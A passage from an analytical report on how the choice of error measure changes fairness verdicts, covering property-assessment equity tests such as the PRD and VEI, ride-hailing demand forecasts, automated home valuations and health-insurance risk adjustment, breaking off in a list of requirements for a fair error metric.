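Expensive homes count for more in the ratio of the totals, so a PRD above 1 suggests regressivity and a PRD below 1 suggests progressivity. Values from 0.98 to 1.03 can indicate good equity. One of the draft's summary tables inverts the PRD, defining it as the weighted mean ratio divided by the mean ratio. This appears to be a mistake, because the draft's results and its guide to interpreting them fit the formula above.

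The *modified Kakwani index* (MKI) comes from research on income inequality. It compares how concentrated assessed values and sale prices are among the more expensive homes. Rank the homes from the lowest sale price (1) to the highest (*n*). Then

*G* = 2 / (*n* × Σ*Sᵢ*) × Σ (rank*ᵢ* − (*n* + 1)/2) × *Sᵢ*

is the Gini coefficient of the sale prices, which is 0 when all prices are equal. Replacing every *S* in the formula with *A*, but keeping the ranking by sale price, gives the concentration index *C* of the assessed values. The MKI is *C*/*G*. It equals 1 if every assessment is the same fraction of the price, and it is lower than 1 if assessments are regressive.

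The other two measures do not rank homes by sale price alone. They use a *proxy* for market value that gives equal weight to the price and the assessment:

*P* = ½ × (*S* + *A*/*M*)

Dividing by *M* puts the assessments on the same level as the prices. (The draft's printed formula omits the half before the assessment, but its text and its worked tables include it.)

*Price-related bias* (PRB) is the slope *b* in a regression of each ratio's percentage distance from the median on the logarithm of the proxy:

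(*rᵢ* − *M*) / *M* = *a* + *b* × log₂(*Pᵢ*)

Because the logarithm has base 2, *b* shows how much the ratio changes when value doubles. A PRB of −0.05 means that each doubling lowers the ratio by 5% of the median, which is regressive. A PRB within ±0.05 tends to indicate good equity.

The *Vertical Equity Indicator* (VEI) is new, and the draft makes it the main test of compliance. An assessor calculates it in seven steps:

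1. Divide each assessed value by the sale price, after adjusting the price for changes in the market since the sale.
2. Calculate the proxy for each home.
3. Sort the homes by proxy and split them into groups of about equal size: two groups for 20 to 50 sales, four for 51 to 500, and ten for more. The test does not apply to fewer than 20 sales.
4. Find each group's median ratio and a 90% confidence interval around it.
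5. Calculate VEI = 100 × (median of the highest-value group − median of the lowest-value group) / *M*. A negative result is regressive and a positive one is progressive.
6. If the VEI is within ±10%, the assessments pass. If it is outside that range but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, they also pass.
7. If the intervals do not overlap, divide the gap between their nearest ends by *M* and multiply by 100. The assessments fail only if this "VEI significance" is above 10%.

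The last two steps make it hard to fail. If the two medians are equally uncertain, requiring a gap between their 90% intervals is about as strict as using a 98% interval for their difference. Failing also requires the gap to be larger than 10%. This protects assessors from penalties based on a few odd sales, but it also lets a small county pass simply because it has too little data. The draft labels such results "acceptable", although "unproven" would be more accurate.

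### Fifty-four sales

IAAO demonstrates the measures on 54 home sales priced from $237,000 to $1,289,000. The draft does not report an MKI for them, but the formula above gives 1.07.

| Measure | Result | Suggested range | What it uses as a home's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COD | 24.65 | 5 to 15 | does not compare by value |
| PRD | 0.993 | 0.98 to 1.03 | sale price |
| MKI | 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.05, or 0.90 to 1.10 where ratios vary widely | sale price |
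| PRB | +0.187 | −0.05 to +0.05 | proxy |
| VEI | +48.5% | −10% to +10% | proxy |

The COD shows that the ratios are very uneven. The PRD indicates almost no vertical inequity, because the mean ratio (0.894) is close to the ratio of the totals (0.900). The PRB, however, indicates that the assessments are strongly progressive, with the ratio rising by 18.7% of the median each time value doubles. This slope is unlikely to be due to chance, since its *t*-value is 3.1 and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.067 to 0.308.

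The assessments are also strongly progressive by the VEI. The median ratio is 0.728 in the lowest-value quarter of homes and 1.149 in the highest. The confidence interval for the lowest quarter ends at 0.848 and the interval for the highest begins at 1.000, which gives a VEI significance of 17.6%, so the assessments fail.

The tests disagree partly because the PRD can miss patterns that the others detect. The ratio of the totals equals the mean ratio plus Cov(*r*, *S*) divided by the mean price, so the PRD is 1 whenever ratios and prices are uncorrelated, even if ratios follow a more complicated pattern. A few very expensive homes can also dominate the covariance. However, dropping the most expensive of the 54 homes, which has a ratio of 0.733, changes the PRD only to 0.988.

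The main reason is how we measure a home's value. If we use the sale price instead of the proxy, the PRB falls from 0.187 to 0.033, which is inside the suggested range, and the VEI also changes.

| Homes grouped by | Median ratio, lowest quarter | Median ratio, highest quarter | VEI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 0.816 | 1.033 | 25.1% | pass, because the intervals overlap |
| Proxy | 0.728 | 1.149 | 48.5% | fail |
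| Assessed value | 0.677 | 1.149 | 54.5% | fail |

The same data look more progressive as the measure of property value shifts from prices towards assessments. This would happen with almost any imperfect assessments, because of how good predictions behave.

### Why good predictions look regressive

The best predictions of home prices vary less than the prices themselves. They can reflect only what the assessor knows, such as floor area and location, while prices also reflect things the assessor can't see. Predictions therefore tend to be too high for low-priced homes and too low for high-priced ones, a pattern called *shrinkage toward the mean*.

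To see how large the effect is, let *ŷ* be the best linear prediction of the price *y*, and let *e* = *y* − *ŷ* be the part the model fails to predict. The two parts are uncorrelated, because otherwise the assessor could use the correlation to improve the prediction. Therefore

Var(*y*) = Var(*ŷ*) + Var(*e*)

and R² is Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*). Now look at the relationship in reverse and ask what the average prediction is for homes that sold at a given price. The slope of that line is

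Cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / Var(*y*) = Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*) = R²

so, provided the relationship is a straight line,

average prediction = mean price + R² × (*y* − mean price)

Suppose the mean price is $300,000 and R² is 0.8. Homes that sold for $100,000 then have an average prediction of 300,000 − 0.8 × 200,000 = $140,000. Homes that sold for $900,000 have an average prediction of 300,000 + 0.8 × 600,000 = $780,000. On average, the predictions are 40% too high for the cheaper homes and 13% too low for the more expensive ones.

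This shifts a good deal of tax from owners of expensive homes to owners of cheap ones. Suppose a town has equal numbers of both kinds of home and needs $10,000 from each pair. The owner of the cheap home would pay $1,000 if assessments were perfect, but pays $1,522 with these average assessments, and the owner of the expensive home pays $522 less.

But grouping the same homes by predicted value shows no bias. The line that predicts price from *ŷ* has a slope of Cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / Var(*ŷ*) = 1, so homes with a prediction of $140,000 sell for $140,000 on average. Assuming straight-line relationships, the table shows what an auditor would find with each grouping method for groups averaging $100,000 and $900,000.

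| Homes grouped by | Average prediction / average price, $100,000 group | Average prediction / average price, $900,000 group |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 140 / 100 = 1.40 | 780 / 900 = 0.87 |
| Average of price and prediction | 111.8 / 88.2 = 1.27 | 864.7 / 935.3 = 0.92 |
| Prediction | 100 / 100 = 1.00 | 900 / 900 = 1.00 |

An assessor could pass the test based on sale price by moving every prediction 25% further from the mean. Homes that sold for $100,000 would then be assessed at $100,000 on average. But homes that the model originally valued at $140,000, and that sell for $140,000 on average, would also be assessed at $100,000. The mean squared error would rise by 25%, and grouping by prediction would show progressivity. No adjustment of this kind can satisfy both tests unless the predictions are perfect.

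The same problem arose with sales forecasts, where sorting by the actual outcome made even a perfect forecast look biased. The natural solution there was to sort by predicted value. This is less satisfying for property tax, because an owner whose home is really worth $100,000 doesn't benefit if other homes with the same assessment are worth more.

### What the proxy corrects

Sale prices are also imperfect measures of value. A seller in a hurry may accept $90,000 for a home worth $100,000, and two eager buyers may push the price of an identical one to $110,000. If the assessor correctly values both at $100,000, their ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91. To an auditor who sorts them by sale price, the assessments look slightly regressive, although neither owner pays too much tax.

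IAAO warns that sorting by sale price biases results towards regressivity, while sorting by assessed value biases them towards progressivity. Overvaluing a home raises both its assessed value and its ratio, so high assessments and high ratios tend to go together. Using the average of the two values at least partly cancels these biases.

They cancel completely only in a special case. Suppose the median ratio is 1. The covariance between the dollar error and the proxy is then

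Cov(*A* − *S*, (*A* + *S*)/2) = ½ × [Var(*A*) − Var(*S*)]

Testing vertical equity against the proxy therefore mostly measures whether assessments vary more or less than prices. If both equal the true value plus random noise, the test is accurate when the two kinds of noise are equally large. Correct assessments look regressive if prices are noisier, and random mistakes look like progressivity if assessments are noisier. The best linear predictor always varies less than prices, so it still looks regressive in the middle row of the table above.

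This casts doubt on the verdict about the 54 sales. If the 54 prices and 54 ratios were paired at random, so that a home's ratio had nothing to do with its price, the PRB would still average about 0.17, because every home with a high ratio would also get a higher proxy. The actual PRB of 0.187 is hardly larger. If the prices are accurate and the assessments erratic, these homes show little real progressivity. In the opposite case, the progressivity is real and the proxy understates it. The COD of 24.65 can't settle which case applies, because it only shows that the prices, the assessments or both are erratic.

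The VEI has two smaller weaknesses. It compares only the highest and lowest groups, so it would miss a county that overvalued only mid-priced homes. In the demonstration, the median ratio rises from 0.728 to 0.862, falls to 0.754 and then rises to 1.149. The draft sensibly recommends plotting all the groups. The VEI also depends slightly on how software assigns homes at the boundaries between groups, and a second common method of assigning them gives a VEI of 51.4%.

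### How much measured regressivity is real?

Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago has used sales data from across the United States to argue that assessments are widely regressive, so owners of cheaper homes pay higher effective tax rates. Critics object that noise in sale prices would create some of this pattern even if every assessment were correct, and the disagreement is over how much of it noise can explain.

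A rough calculation suggests that noise can explain only a gentle slope. Suppose every assessment is correct, and the logarithms of true values in a county have a standard deviation of 0.5. If sale prices typically miss the true value by 10%, the ratio will appear to fall by about 2.6% each time the sale price doubles. If they miss by 20%, the apparent fall will be about 9%, well beyond the ±5% guideline for PRB.

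Noise in sale prices could, by itself, give the cheapest tenth of homes twice the ratio of the most expensive tenth only if about a third of homes sold for either at least 1.4 times their true value or less than about 70% of it. That is hard to believe for ordinary houses, but less so for vacant land in remote areas.

Missing information, like noise in prices, makes the ratio of assessment to price fall as prices rise, but it also makes the assessments themselves wrong. Suppose a home sells for $100,000 because its interior is run-down, and the assessor, who has never been inside, values it at $140,000. The price is right, so the owner pays too much tax, even if the records allowed no better prediction.

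Prices and assessments from a single round of sales cannot show whether regressivity comes from noise in sale prices or from information missing from the assessments, but a second sale of the same homes could. An auditor would sort homes by their first sale price and calculate the ratios from the second, adjusted for changes in the market. Regressivity caused by noise, such as a hurried seller, would disappear because the noise affects only one of the two prices. It would remain if the assessments missed something that affects both prices, such as a run-down interior. The test would work only for homes whose condition had not changed, and homes that sell twice within a short time may be unusual.

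Independent appraisals could serve the same purpose. IAAO also describes John Clapp's 1990 statistical correction for errors in prices, which uses two regressions. A slope of 1 in the second regression indicates vertical equity, and a higher slope indicates regressivity. But the correction discards some of the data and does not reveal more complicated patterns.

### Idaho's results

In Idaho, local assessments fail the test of vertical equity (PRD) much more often than the test of dispersion (COD). Dornfest (2026), in *2025 Ratio Study*, reports results for 132 categories, each covering one type of property in one county. Of these, 9.8% failed the COD test and 43.2% failed the PRD test. Both figures were lower than the year before.

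Noise in prices raises the PRD even if every assessment is correct. Lognormal noise inflates the average of ratios but not the ratio of totals, so the PRD in that case is exp(*s*²), where *s* is the noise in prices. Noise of about 17% is enough to raise it above 1.03. The last column of the table gives the PRD we would expect if the whole COD came from noise in prices.

| Property type, statewide | Sales | COD | PRD | PRD from price noise alone |
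|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 25,689 | 8.0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Vacant residential land | 1,754 | 20.0 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Commercial buildings | 507 | 17.2 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Vacant commercial land | 101 | 21.0 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Manufactured homes | 749 | 27.5 | 1.03 | 1.12 |

None of the actual PRDs is higher than noise alone could produce, so a PRD slightly above 1.03 is weak evidence of regressivity where prices are erratic. Idaho's assessments may still be unfair, because some of the spread must come from the assessors' own mistakes, and pooling the counties can hide local problems.

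For vacant residential land, the PRD was outside the range of 0.98 to 1.03 in 22 of the 38 counties studied, and above it in 21 of those. Some of these results rest on very few sales, such as Camas County's 1.17 from seven. Kootenai County's 1.11 is harder to dismiss because it comes from 213 sales. The average of the ratios there was 90%, while the ratio of the totals was 81%. However, the COD was 23.5, so price noise could still account for much of the difference.

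### An unfinished standard

The VEI is still a proposal. IAAO (2025) introduced it as the main test of vertical equity in the first draft of a new *Standard on Ratio Studies*, which it released for comment. The current standard (IAAO, 2013) remains in force and is voluntary unless a state adopts it.

Some experts objected to relying on a single test. The Lincoln Institute, a land policy research organisation, had written that it wanted the standard to recommend several measures (IAAO, *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Other respondents had said much the same, according to IAAO's summary of changes for the second draft (2026). That draft therefore also describes the PRB, MKI and PRD, but still uses the VEI to decide whether assessments comply.

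When the second draft came out in May 2026, IAAO's *New draft Ratio Studies standard exposed* (2026) stated that the 2013 version would remain the recommended guidance until the board approved a final text. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that a third draft was due in late July. The board agreed that it preferred the VEI but that assessors could use the other measures.

No notice of adoption had been found by early December 2026. IAAO's October conference session *Ratio Studies Reimagined* (2026) presented the "new version", but its description did not mention board approval. States also write the old standard into their own rules. Indiana, for example, requires assessors to use the 2013 methods to adjust older sale prices in their 2026 studies (Lucas and Wood, 2026).

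## Audits in which the choice of measure mattered

Property assessors have official tests to follow, but researchers who audit other kinds of prediction usually choose their own measure. That choice can determine which group seems badly served.

### Ride demand in Chicago

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, tested forecasts of ride-hailing trips in Chicago. They divided part of the city into 175 cells of one square kilometre and used the previous six hours of trips to forecast how many would start in each cell in the next hour. Black residents were the majority in 73 cells. The table gives the MAE, in trips per hour, on test data from August to December 2019.

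| Model | All cells | Majority-Black cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7.16 | 1.36 | 11.31 |
| Conv-LSTM | 6.36 | 1.81 | 9.61 |
| SA-Net | 6.28 | 1.69 | 9.56 |

ARIMA is a classical statistical method that uses only a cell's own past trips. Conv-LSTM is a neural network that also learns from neighbouring cells. SA-Net is Zheng and colleagues' network, which gives more weight to neighbouring cells with similar residents.

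By absolute error, Conv-LSTM seems to serve the majority-Black cells far better, because its MAE in the other cells is 5.3 times as large. The mean percentage error gives the opposite impression. Forecasts were on average 35% too low in majority-Black cells and 1% too high elsewhere. (Zheng and colleagues subtract the prediction from the actual value, so they report these figures as +0.350 and −0.011.)

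Absolute and percentage errors often rank groups differently when one group has much more demand, as the other cells do here. But only the mean percentage error keeps the sign of each error, so forecasts that are too high can offset those that are too low. The other cells' forecasts were 1% too high on average because their percentage errors almost cancelled, and the individual forecasts could still have been inaccurate. The tables don't give a MAPE for each group, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from dividing by demand and how much from keeping the sign.

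Zheng and colleagues chose a relative measure because absolute ones can make errors in disadvantaged areas look insignificant. They also interpret a 35% shortfall as a person's chance of not getting a ride if the company sends exactly as many cars as the model predicts. That would be right if every hour had the same number of trips. If a cell instead has 1 trip in one hour (forecast 0.4) and 9 in the next (forecast 9), the average shortfall is 30%, but only 0.6 of the 10 passengers, or 6%, would miss out.

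The comparison with ARIMA is more convincing because it uses the same cells for both models, so differences in demand between the groups don't affect it. Switching from ARIMA to Conv-LSTM cut the overall MAE by 11% but raised it by 33% in majority-Black cells. The other cells account for 88% of Conv-LSTM's total error, so an analyst who looked only at the overall figure would have switched. All five neural networks in the study had a higher MAE in majority-Black cells than any of the three classical methods.

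The results by income need more caution. Zheng and colleagues classify 90 cells as low-income and 85 as high-income, but the MAEs they report for the two groups average to the overall MAE only if there were about 129 low-income cells and 46 high-income ones.

### How much of the gap is real?

When calculating percentage errors, Zheng and colleagues left out every hour in which a cell's demand was 0.1 trips or less. Because trips are whole numbers, this removed every hour with no trips, which can make a correct forecast for a quiet zone look much too low. ARIMA's MAE of 1.36 is about the lowest achievable for a cell that averages three trips an hour, which suggests that many of the majority-Black cells were quiet.

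The loss used to train the networks could add to this effect. It is the squared error plus ten times the squared percentage error, with the percentage part again leaving out hours with no trips. The same error therefore counts 11 times as much in an hour with 1 trip as in an hour with none, and almost the same in an hour with 100 trips as in an hour with none. The table shows the forecast that minimises this loss, assuming that trips follow a Poisson distribution and that the loss applies to trip counts.

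| Average trips per hour | Forecast with the lowest loss | Mean percentage error with zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | −32% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −18% |
| 2 | 1.50 | −14% |
| 4 | 2.84 | −6% |
| 100 | 100 | +1% |

In the quietest cell, the forecast is more than three times the true average, yet it appears to be 32% too low. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern, with quiet cells apparently under-predicted and busy ones slightly over-predicted. It would appear even if the networks learned everything they could from the data. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because cells would have to average about 0.2 trips an hour to produce a figure near 35%. The percentage part of the loss could also explain some of the increase in MAE, since it pulls forecasts in quiet cells away from typical demand.

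A better check would be each group's ratio of totals, with the zeros included. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), partly supports the original finding. It measured signed errors in trips, which don't require dividing by demand, and found that a standard network forecast too many trips in central Chicago and too few in the south of the city, where minority populations are larger. But it used a different network, so it doesn't show how large the problem was with Conv-LSTM.

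Both studies treat recorded trips as true demand. A passenger who gives up because no driver is nearby leaves no record, so demand in badly served areas may be higher than recorded. Zheng and colleagues warn that low forecasts could then be self-fulfilling, because poor service would reduce the number of trips available to train the next model.

### Adding a fairness penalty

To reduce the gap, Zheng and colleagues multiplied each cell's percentage error by a standardised measure of its share of Black residents, added up the results and penalised totals far from zero. With the heaviest penalty, the percentage gap for Conv-LSTM fell from 0.361 to 0.084, while the overall MAE barely changed, from 6.358 to 6.370. For SA-Net, the gap fell from 0.272 to 0.111 and the MAE fell slightly.

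This shows that the penalty barely reduced citywide accuracy. We can't tell whether the same is true in majority-Black cells, because Zheng and colleagues don't report the MAE by group after adding the penalty. If the MAE in those cells had risen by 0.18 trips, or 10%, a fall of 0.13 in the other cells would have kept the increase from showing in the citywide MAE.

A mean percentage error can also be near zero even when forecasts are wrong at particular times of day. With the heaviest penalty, Conv-LSTM's forecasts for majority-Black cells were about right on average in the morning peak but too high after 6 pm.

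The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Penalising the income gap instead of the racial gap cut Conv-LSTM's racial gap to 0.002, lower than the race penalty did. With SA-Net, the income penalty cut the racial gap only to 0.207. Each result averages just three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### From forecasts to waiting times

In *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used data from Manhattan to test whether fairer forecasts lead to fairer service. They forecast demand in 63 taxi zones every five minutes, used the forecasts to move idle cars in a simulation with 2,000 vehicles, and measured how long passengers waited.

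The study's main fairness measure was the variance of percentage errors across zones. The study also penalised forecasts that were too high, because cars are limited and sending one where nobody needs it is wasteful. The Chicago study, by contrast, had treated low forecasts as the danger.

| Forecast | Variance of percentage errors | Average wait (seconds) | Standard deviation of waits across zones (seconds) |
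|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand, known in advance | 0 | 89.65 | 22.07 |
| Standard network | 9.05 | 89.83 | 22.52 |
| Light penalty for uneven errors | 8.93 | 89.39 | 21.06 |
| Heavy penalty for uneven errors | 3.32 | 90.44 | 20.62 |

The last two rows also include a penalty for forecasting too high and a network that uses data on race and poverty. With the heavy penalty, the variance of percentage errors fell by 63%, but much of this drop may have come from lower forecasts. The average forecast went from almost exactly right to 1.49 trips too low, and the MAE rose by 13%. Low forecasts tend to reduce this variance. For example, a model that always forecast zero would be off by exactly 100% in every zone with a trip, so the variance across those zones would be zero.

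Guo and colleagues also report a generalised entropy index, after adding a constant to every percentage error to avoid negative values. Their results imply a constant of about 87, or 8,700%. The index is therefore close to the variance divided by 15,000 and provides almost no information beyond the variance itself.

The variance was also a poor guide to how even the service was. The lightly penalised forecast had nearly the same variance as the standard network but achieved most of the improvement in waiting times. Perfect knowledge of demand led to less even waits than either of the penalised forecasts. These differences are under two seconds and come from one simulated day, so they cannot show which forecast would be fairest in practice. Measuring waits is still the right approach, because passengers experience the wait and not the forecast error.

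### Automated home valuations

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's price from sales and property records without a human appraiser. US lenders use AVMs in some mortgage decisions, and researchers disagree about whether the models are less accurate in Black neighbourhoods.

In *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) of the Urban Institute compared automated valuations with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC. According to DS News, errors in dollars were larger in majority-white neighbourhoods, but errors as a percentage of the price were larger in majority-Black ones. MReport described an earlier Urban Institute paper, which found that lower prices substantially increased the percentage error in majority-Black neighbourhoods in all three cities.

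The Urban Institute gives the example of an automated valuation model (AVM) that values a $115,000 home at $100,000 and a $415,000 home at $400,000. Both valuations are $15,000 too low. The Institute calculates the errors as 15% and 4% by dividing by the estimate. Dividing by the sale price, which is more usual, gives 13% and 3.6%.

The percentage error might matter more than the dollar error to a buyer who needs a mortgage. If the lender will lend 80% of the valuation, each low valuation means that the buyer needs $12,000 more in cash than expected. That raises the cash needed from $23,000 to $35,000 (52%) for the cheaper home and from $83,000 to $95,000 (14%) for the more expensive one. The buyer of the cheaper home is probably more likely to have to abandon the purchase.

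Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, report that in Atlanta in 2018 the average percentage error was 31.1% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 12.5% in majority-white ones. They estimate that prices were 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods, other things being equal, which would make homes in majority-white neighbourhoods about 2.8 times as expensive. Multiplying the percentage errors by these relative prices suggests that dollar errors were about 12% larger in majority-white neighbourhoods. This rough calculation is consistent with the conflict between percentage and dollar measures that the Urban Institute had found earlier.

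The average error was 43.1% in majority-Black neighbourhoods that had been redlined, meaning that a federal agency had marked them on maps in the 1930s as risky for mortgage lending. Neal, Perry and Zhu estimate that redlining adds 5.7 percentage points to the error, even after accounting for its effect on prices. That is $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296.

These figures ignore the direction of the errors. Because its predictions shrink toward the mean, an AVM is likely to value many cheap homes too high, which could help a seller but lead a buyer to borrow too much. A larger percentage error in majority-Black neighbourhoods therefore does not prove that AVMs undervalue homes there.

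Better data and methods have not removed the gap. *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) controlled for the condition of homes in Atlanta and Memphis. The percentage error was still up to 5 percentage points higher in majority-Black areas, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, a later article by the same researchers in a journal of the US housing department, reached a similar conclusion using more sophisticated machine learning.

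### Why Veros found no gap

Veros found no evidence of racial bias in VeroVALUE, an automated valuation model (AVM) that it sells. Its chief executive sent the study to federal regulators in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models 2023* (Bozorgi, 2023). The study covers 50 ZIP codes in Chicago. It compares sale prices from December 2021 with the AVM's estimates from just before each sale, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert*.

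| | Urban Institute | Veros |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC | Chicago, later five cities including Atlanta |
| Comparison | majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods | ZIP codes with different racial compositions |
| Measure | average size of the error as a percentage of price | share of homes valued more than 15% too low, share valued more than 15% too high, and median absolute error |
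| Result | larger errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods | no significant link with racial composition |

Veros and the Urban Institute both seem to have used relative measures, so a difference between dollars and percentages doesn't explain their disagreement. The 15% limits are relative, and Veros's median error seems to be too, since National Mortgage News gives its relationship to race in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

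The choice between a median and an average may matter more. If five homes in one area have errors of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and five in another have errors of 2%, 4%, 6%, 30% and 60%, both medians are 6%, but the averages are 6% and 20.4%. Veros's 15% limits would detect the two large errors in the second area, but would count a 16% error the same as a 60% one.

VeroVALUE also doesn't value every home. It combines several models, and when they disagree strongly, it either returns no value or gives one with a low confidence score. This is sensible for a lender, but it can remove the homes that are hardest to value from an audit. If more of them are in majority-Black areas, the errors on the remaining homes will understate the gap. An audit should therefore report the share of homes in each area that received no valuation.

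With only 50 ZIP codes, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. If half the ZIP codes were majority-Black and the ZIP codes' average errors had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each half, a true gap of 2.8 points would fail to reach significance about half the time. After controlling for condition, the Urban Institute found a gap of at most 5 points.

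Veros later repeated its study in Chicago, Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia and again found no evidence of bias. Because Atlanta is also in the Urban Institute's studies, differences between cities can't fully explain the disagreement. But the studies used different AVMs, and one may be better than the other.

In Los Angeles, Veros's researchers found similar valuations on both sides of old redlining boundaries after controlling for the physical features of homes, according to Inman's *Veros says its AVM isn't tripped up by historical redlining boundaries* (2023). Prediction errors, which Neal, Perry and Zhu measured in Atlanta, could still differ across those boundaries. Veros's researchers also warned that their result might not apply to other cities or AVMs.

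Veros has a commercial interest in the answer. Bozorgi opposed detailed rules and recommended that regulators use the methods in Veros's own studies as a baseline for testing discrimination. The Urban Institute doesn't sell an AVM, but its researchers, Neal, Perry and Zhu, used their results to argue for more federal regulation. None of this makes the findings wrong. An independent auditor could best settle the dispute by running several AVMs on the same homes and reporting both dollar and percentage errors.

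US regulators have not settled which measure to use. In 2023, US agencies proposed that lenders' quality controls for automated valuation models should cover compliance with laws against discrimination. The final rule, adopted in 2024, kept this requirement but did not prescribe a test. In a study of house price models, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) still described a gap in knowledge about how far different machine-learning methods show racial or ethnic bias.

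Every study here treats the sale price as the true value. Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* objects that even an AVM that predicted every price perfectly would reproduce any discrimination in those prices. If buyers pay less for a home because it is in a Black neighbourhood, that AVM would pass every test above and still undervalue the home.

### Payments to health insurers

Several US insurance programmes use a formula, called risk adjustment, to predict the cost of each person's care and pay insurers accordingly. If the formula underestimates costs for people with a particular illness, insurers lose money on them. The law forbids insurers to reject individuals, but an insurer can discourage a group from joining, for example by including few psychiatrists in its network.

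Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, examined payments for people with mental health and substance use disorders. They used three measures that keep the direction of the error:

- net compensation, the group's average predicted spending minus its average actual spending;
- mean residual difference, the group's net compensation minus that of everyone else;
- predictive ratio, the group's total predicted spending divided by its total actual spending.

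A negative net compensation or a predictive ratio below 1 means insurers receive too little. *Limitations of P-Values and R2 for Stepwise Regression Building* (Rose and McGuire, 2018) states that US audits usually report predictive ratios, while European ones more often report net compensation.

Zink and Rose took a random sample of 100,000 people with private insurance and used their age, sex and diagnoses in 2015 to predict their spending in 2016. The 13.8% with mental health or substance use disorders spent an average of $11,520, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. The table compares ordinary regression with a version that requires the average prediction for people with these disorders to equal their average spending.

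| | Ordinary regression | Constrained regression |
|---|---|---|
| Net compensation, people with the disorders | −$1,872 | −$46 |
| Net compensation, everyone else | +$293 | +$4 |
| Mean residual difference | −$2,165 | −$50 |
| Predictive ratio, people with the disorders | 0.837 | 0.996 |
| Predictive ratio, everyone else | 1.050 | 1.001 |
| R² | 12.9% | 12.4% |

The constraint removed 98% of the shortfall and reduced R² by only half a percentage point. (The shortfall is not exactly zero because Zink and Rose tested the formula on people whose data they had not used to fit it.)

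All the measures agree here, partly because some contain almost the same information. When a formula gets total spending right, any shortfall for one group is matched by a surplus for everyone else, so the mean residual difference equals the net compensation divided by the other group's share of the population. Zink and Rose also propose a covariance-based measure, which equals the size of the mean residual difference multiplied by both groups' shares.

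Net compensation and the mean residual difference can give different results when a formula underpays for everyone. If it pays $2,000 too little for each person in both groups, the mean residual difference is zero, although insurers lose money on every customer.

### Equal shortfalls, unequal ratios

The choice between dollars and ratios matters more when both groups being compared are underpaid. In this invented example, payments fall $2,000 short for each person in both groups.

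| | People with depression | People with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Average payment | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| Net compensation | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Predictive ratio | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An insurer loses the same amount per person in both groups, so by net compensation it has an equal reason to avoid each. People with depression fare much worse on the predictive ratio, because payments fall a fifth short of the cost of their care.

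A regulator who wanted every predictive ratio to be at least 0.95 would add $1,500 to the payment for each person with depression and nothing for people with heart failure. Insurers would then lose $500 on each person with depression and $2,000 on each person with heart failure. If the aim is to stop insurers from avoiding certain patients, net compensation seems the better guide, since profits are in dollars. The ratio is more informative if insurers respond to low payments by cutting services in proportion.

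### What the group average can hide

Correcting a group's average doesn't correct the payment for each person in it. The formula includes only some diagnoses, and these cover 2.6% of the sample, although 13.8% have a mental health or substance use disorder. The constrained regression has no variable for the whole group, so it raises payments through other variables. The payment for schizophrenia, for example, rose by 180%.

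If all the extra money went to people with recognised diagnoses, each would bring in about $9,700 more on average, and the others would bring in nothing extra. The group's net compensation would be close to zero, but insurers would still have a reason to avoid most of its members.

Focusing on one group can also harm another. Rose and McGuire started with a formula that left out mental health and substance use diagnoses. In a sample of four million people, payments for those with such conditions fell $2,822 short, a quarter of the group's average spending. Adding two substance use diagnoses to a formula that already had two for mental health reduced the shortfall by 11% but left R² unchanged, so an analyst who looked only at R² would have left them out. But removing kidney conditions from the formula reduced the shortfall by a further 2%. Choosing diagnoses only to reduce this group's shortfall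 would therefore have meant removing kidney conditions, at the expense of people with kidney disease.

The small loss of accuracy in Zink and Rose's main result may not hold for other formulas. In one of their simulations, with samples of 1,000 people and a poorly specified formula, the same constraint cut R² from 56% to −33.5%. A penalty on the group's shortfall worked better in some simulations, but this penalty keeps falling after the shortfall reaches zero. Giving it too much weight in the insurance data therefore led to large overpayments for the group and cut R² to 9%.

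All the measures compare predictions with what insurers spent. Zink and Rose acknowledge that this assumes the spending data are unbiased. If people with mental illness receive too little care because insurers discourage them from seeking it, a formula can have a predictive ratio of 1 and still pay for too little treatment.

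## What a fair error metric should satisfy

The problems in these audits suggest eight requirements for a measure of how fairly a model's errors fall on different units or groups.

1. *Harm.* If one group bears more harm from the model's errors than another, the measure shows that group as worse served.
2. *Units of measurement.* Multiplying every prediction and every true value by the same positive number changes no verdict.
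3. *Small values.* Every unit gets a finite score, even if its true value is zero. If the absolute error stays the same while the true value shrinks, the score stays below some limit.
4. *Direction.* Turning a group's over-predictions into under-predictions of the same size changes the result.
5. *No levelling down.* The result never improves when predictions get worse for some units and better for none.
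6. *Truthfulness.* A model that predicts the agreed target, such as the mean, for every unit gets the best possible expected result.
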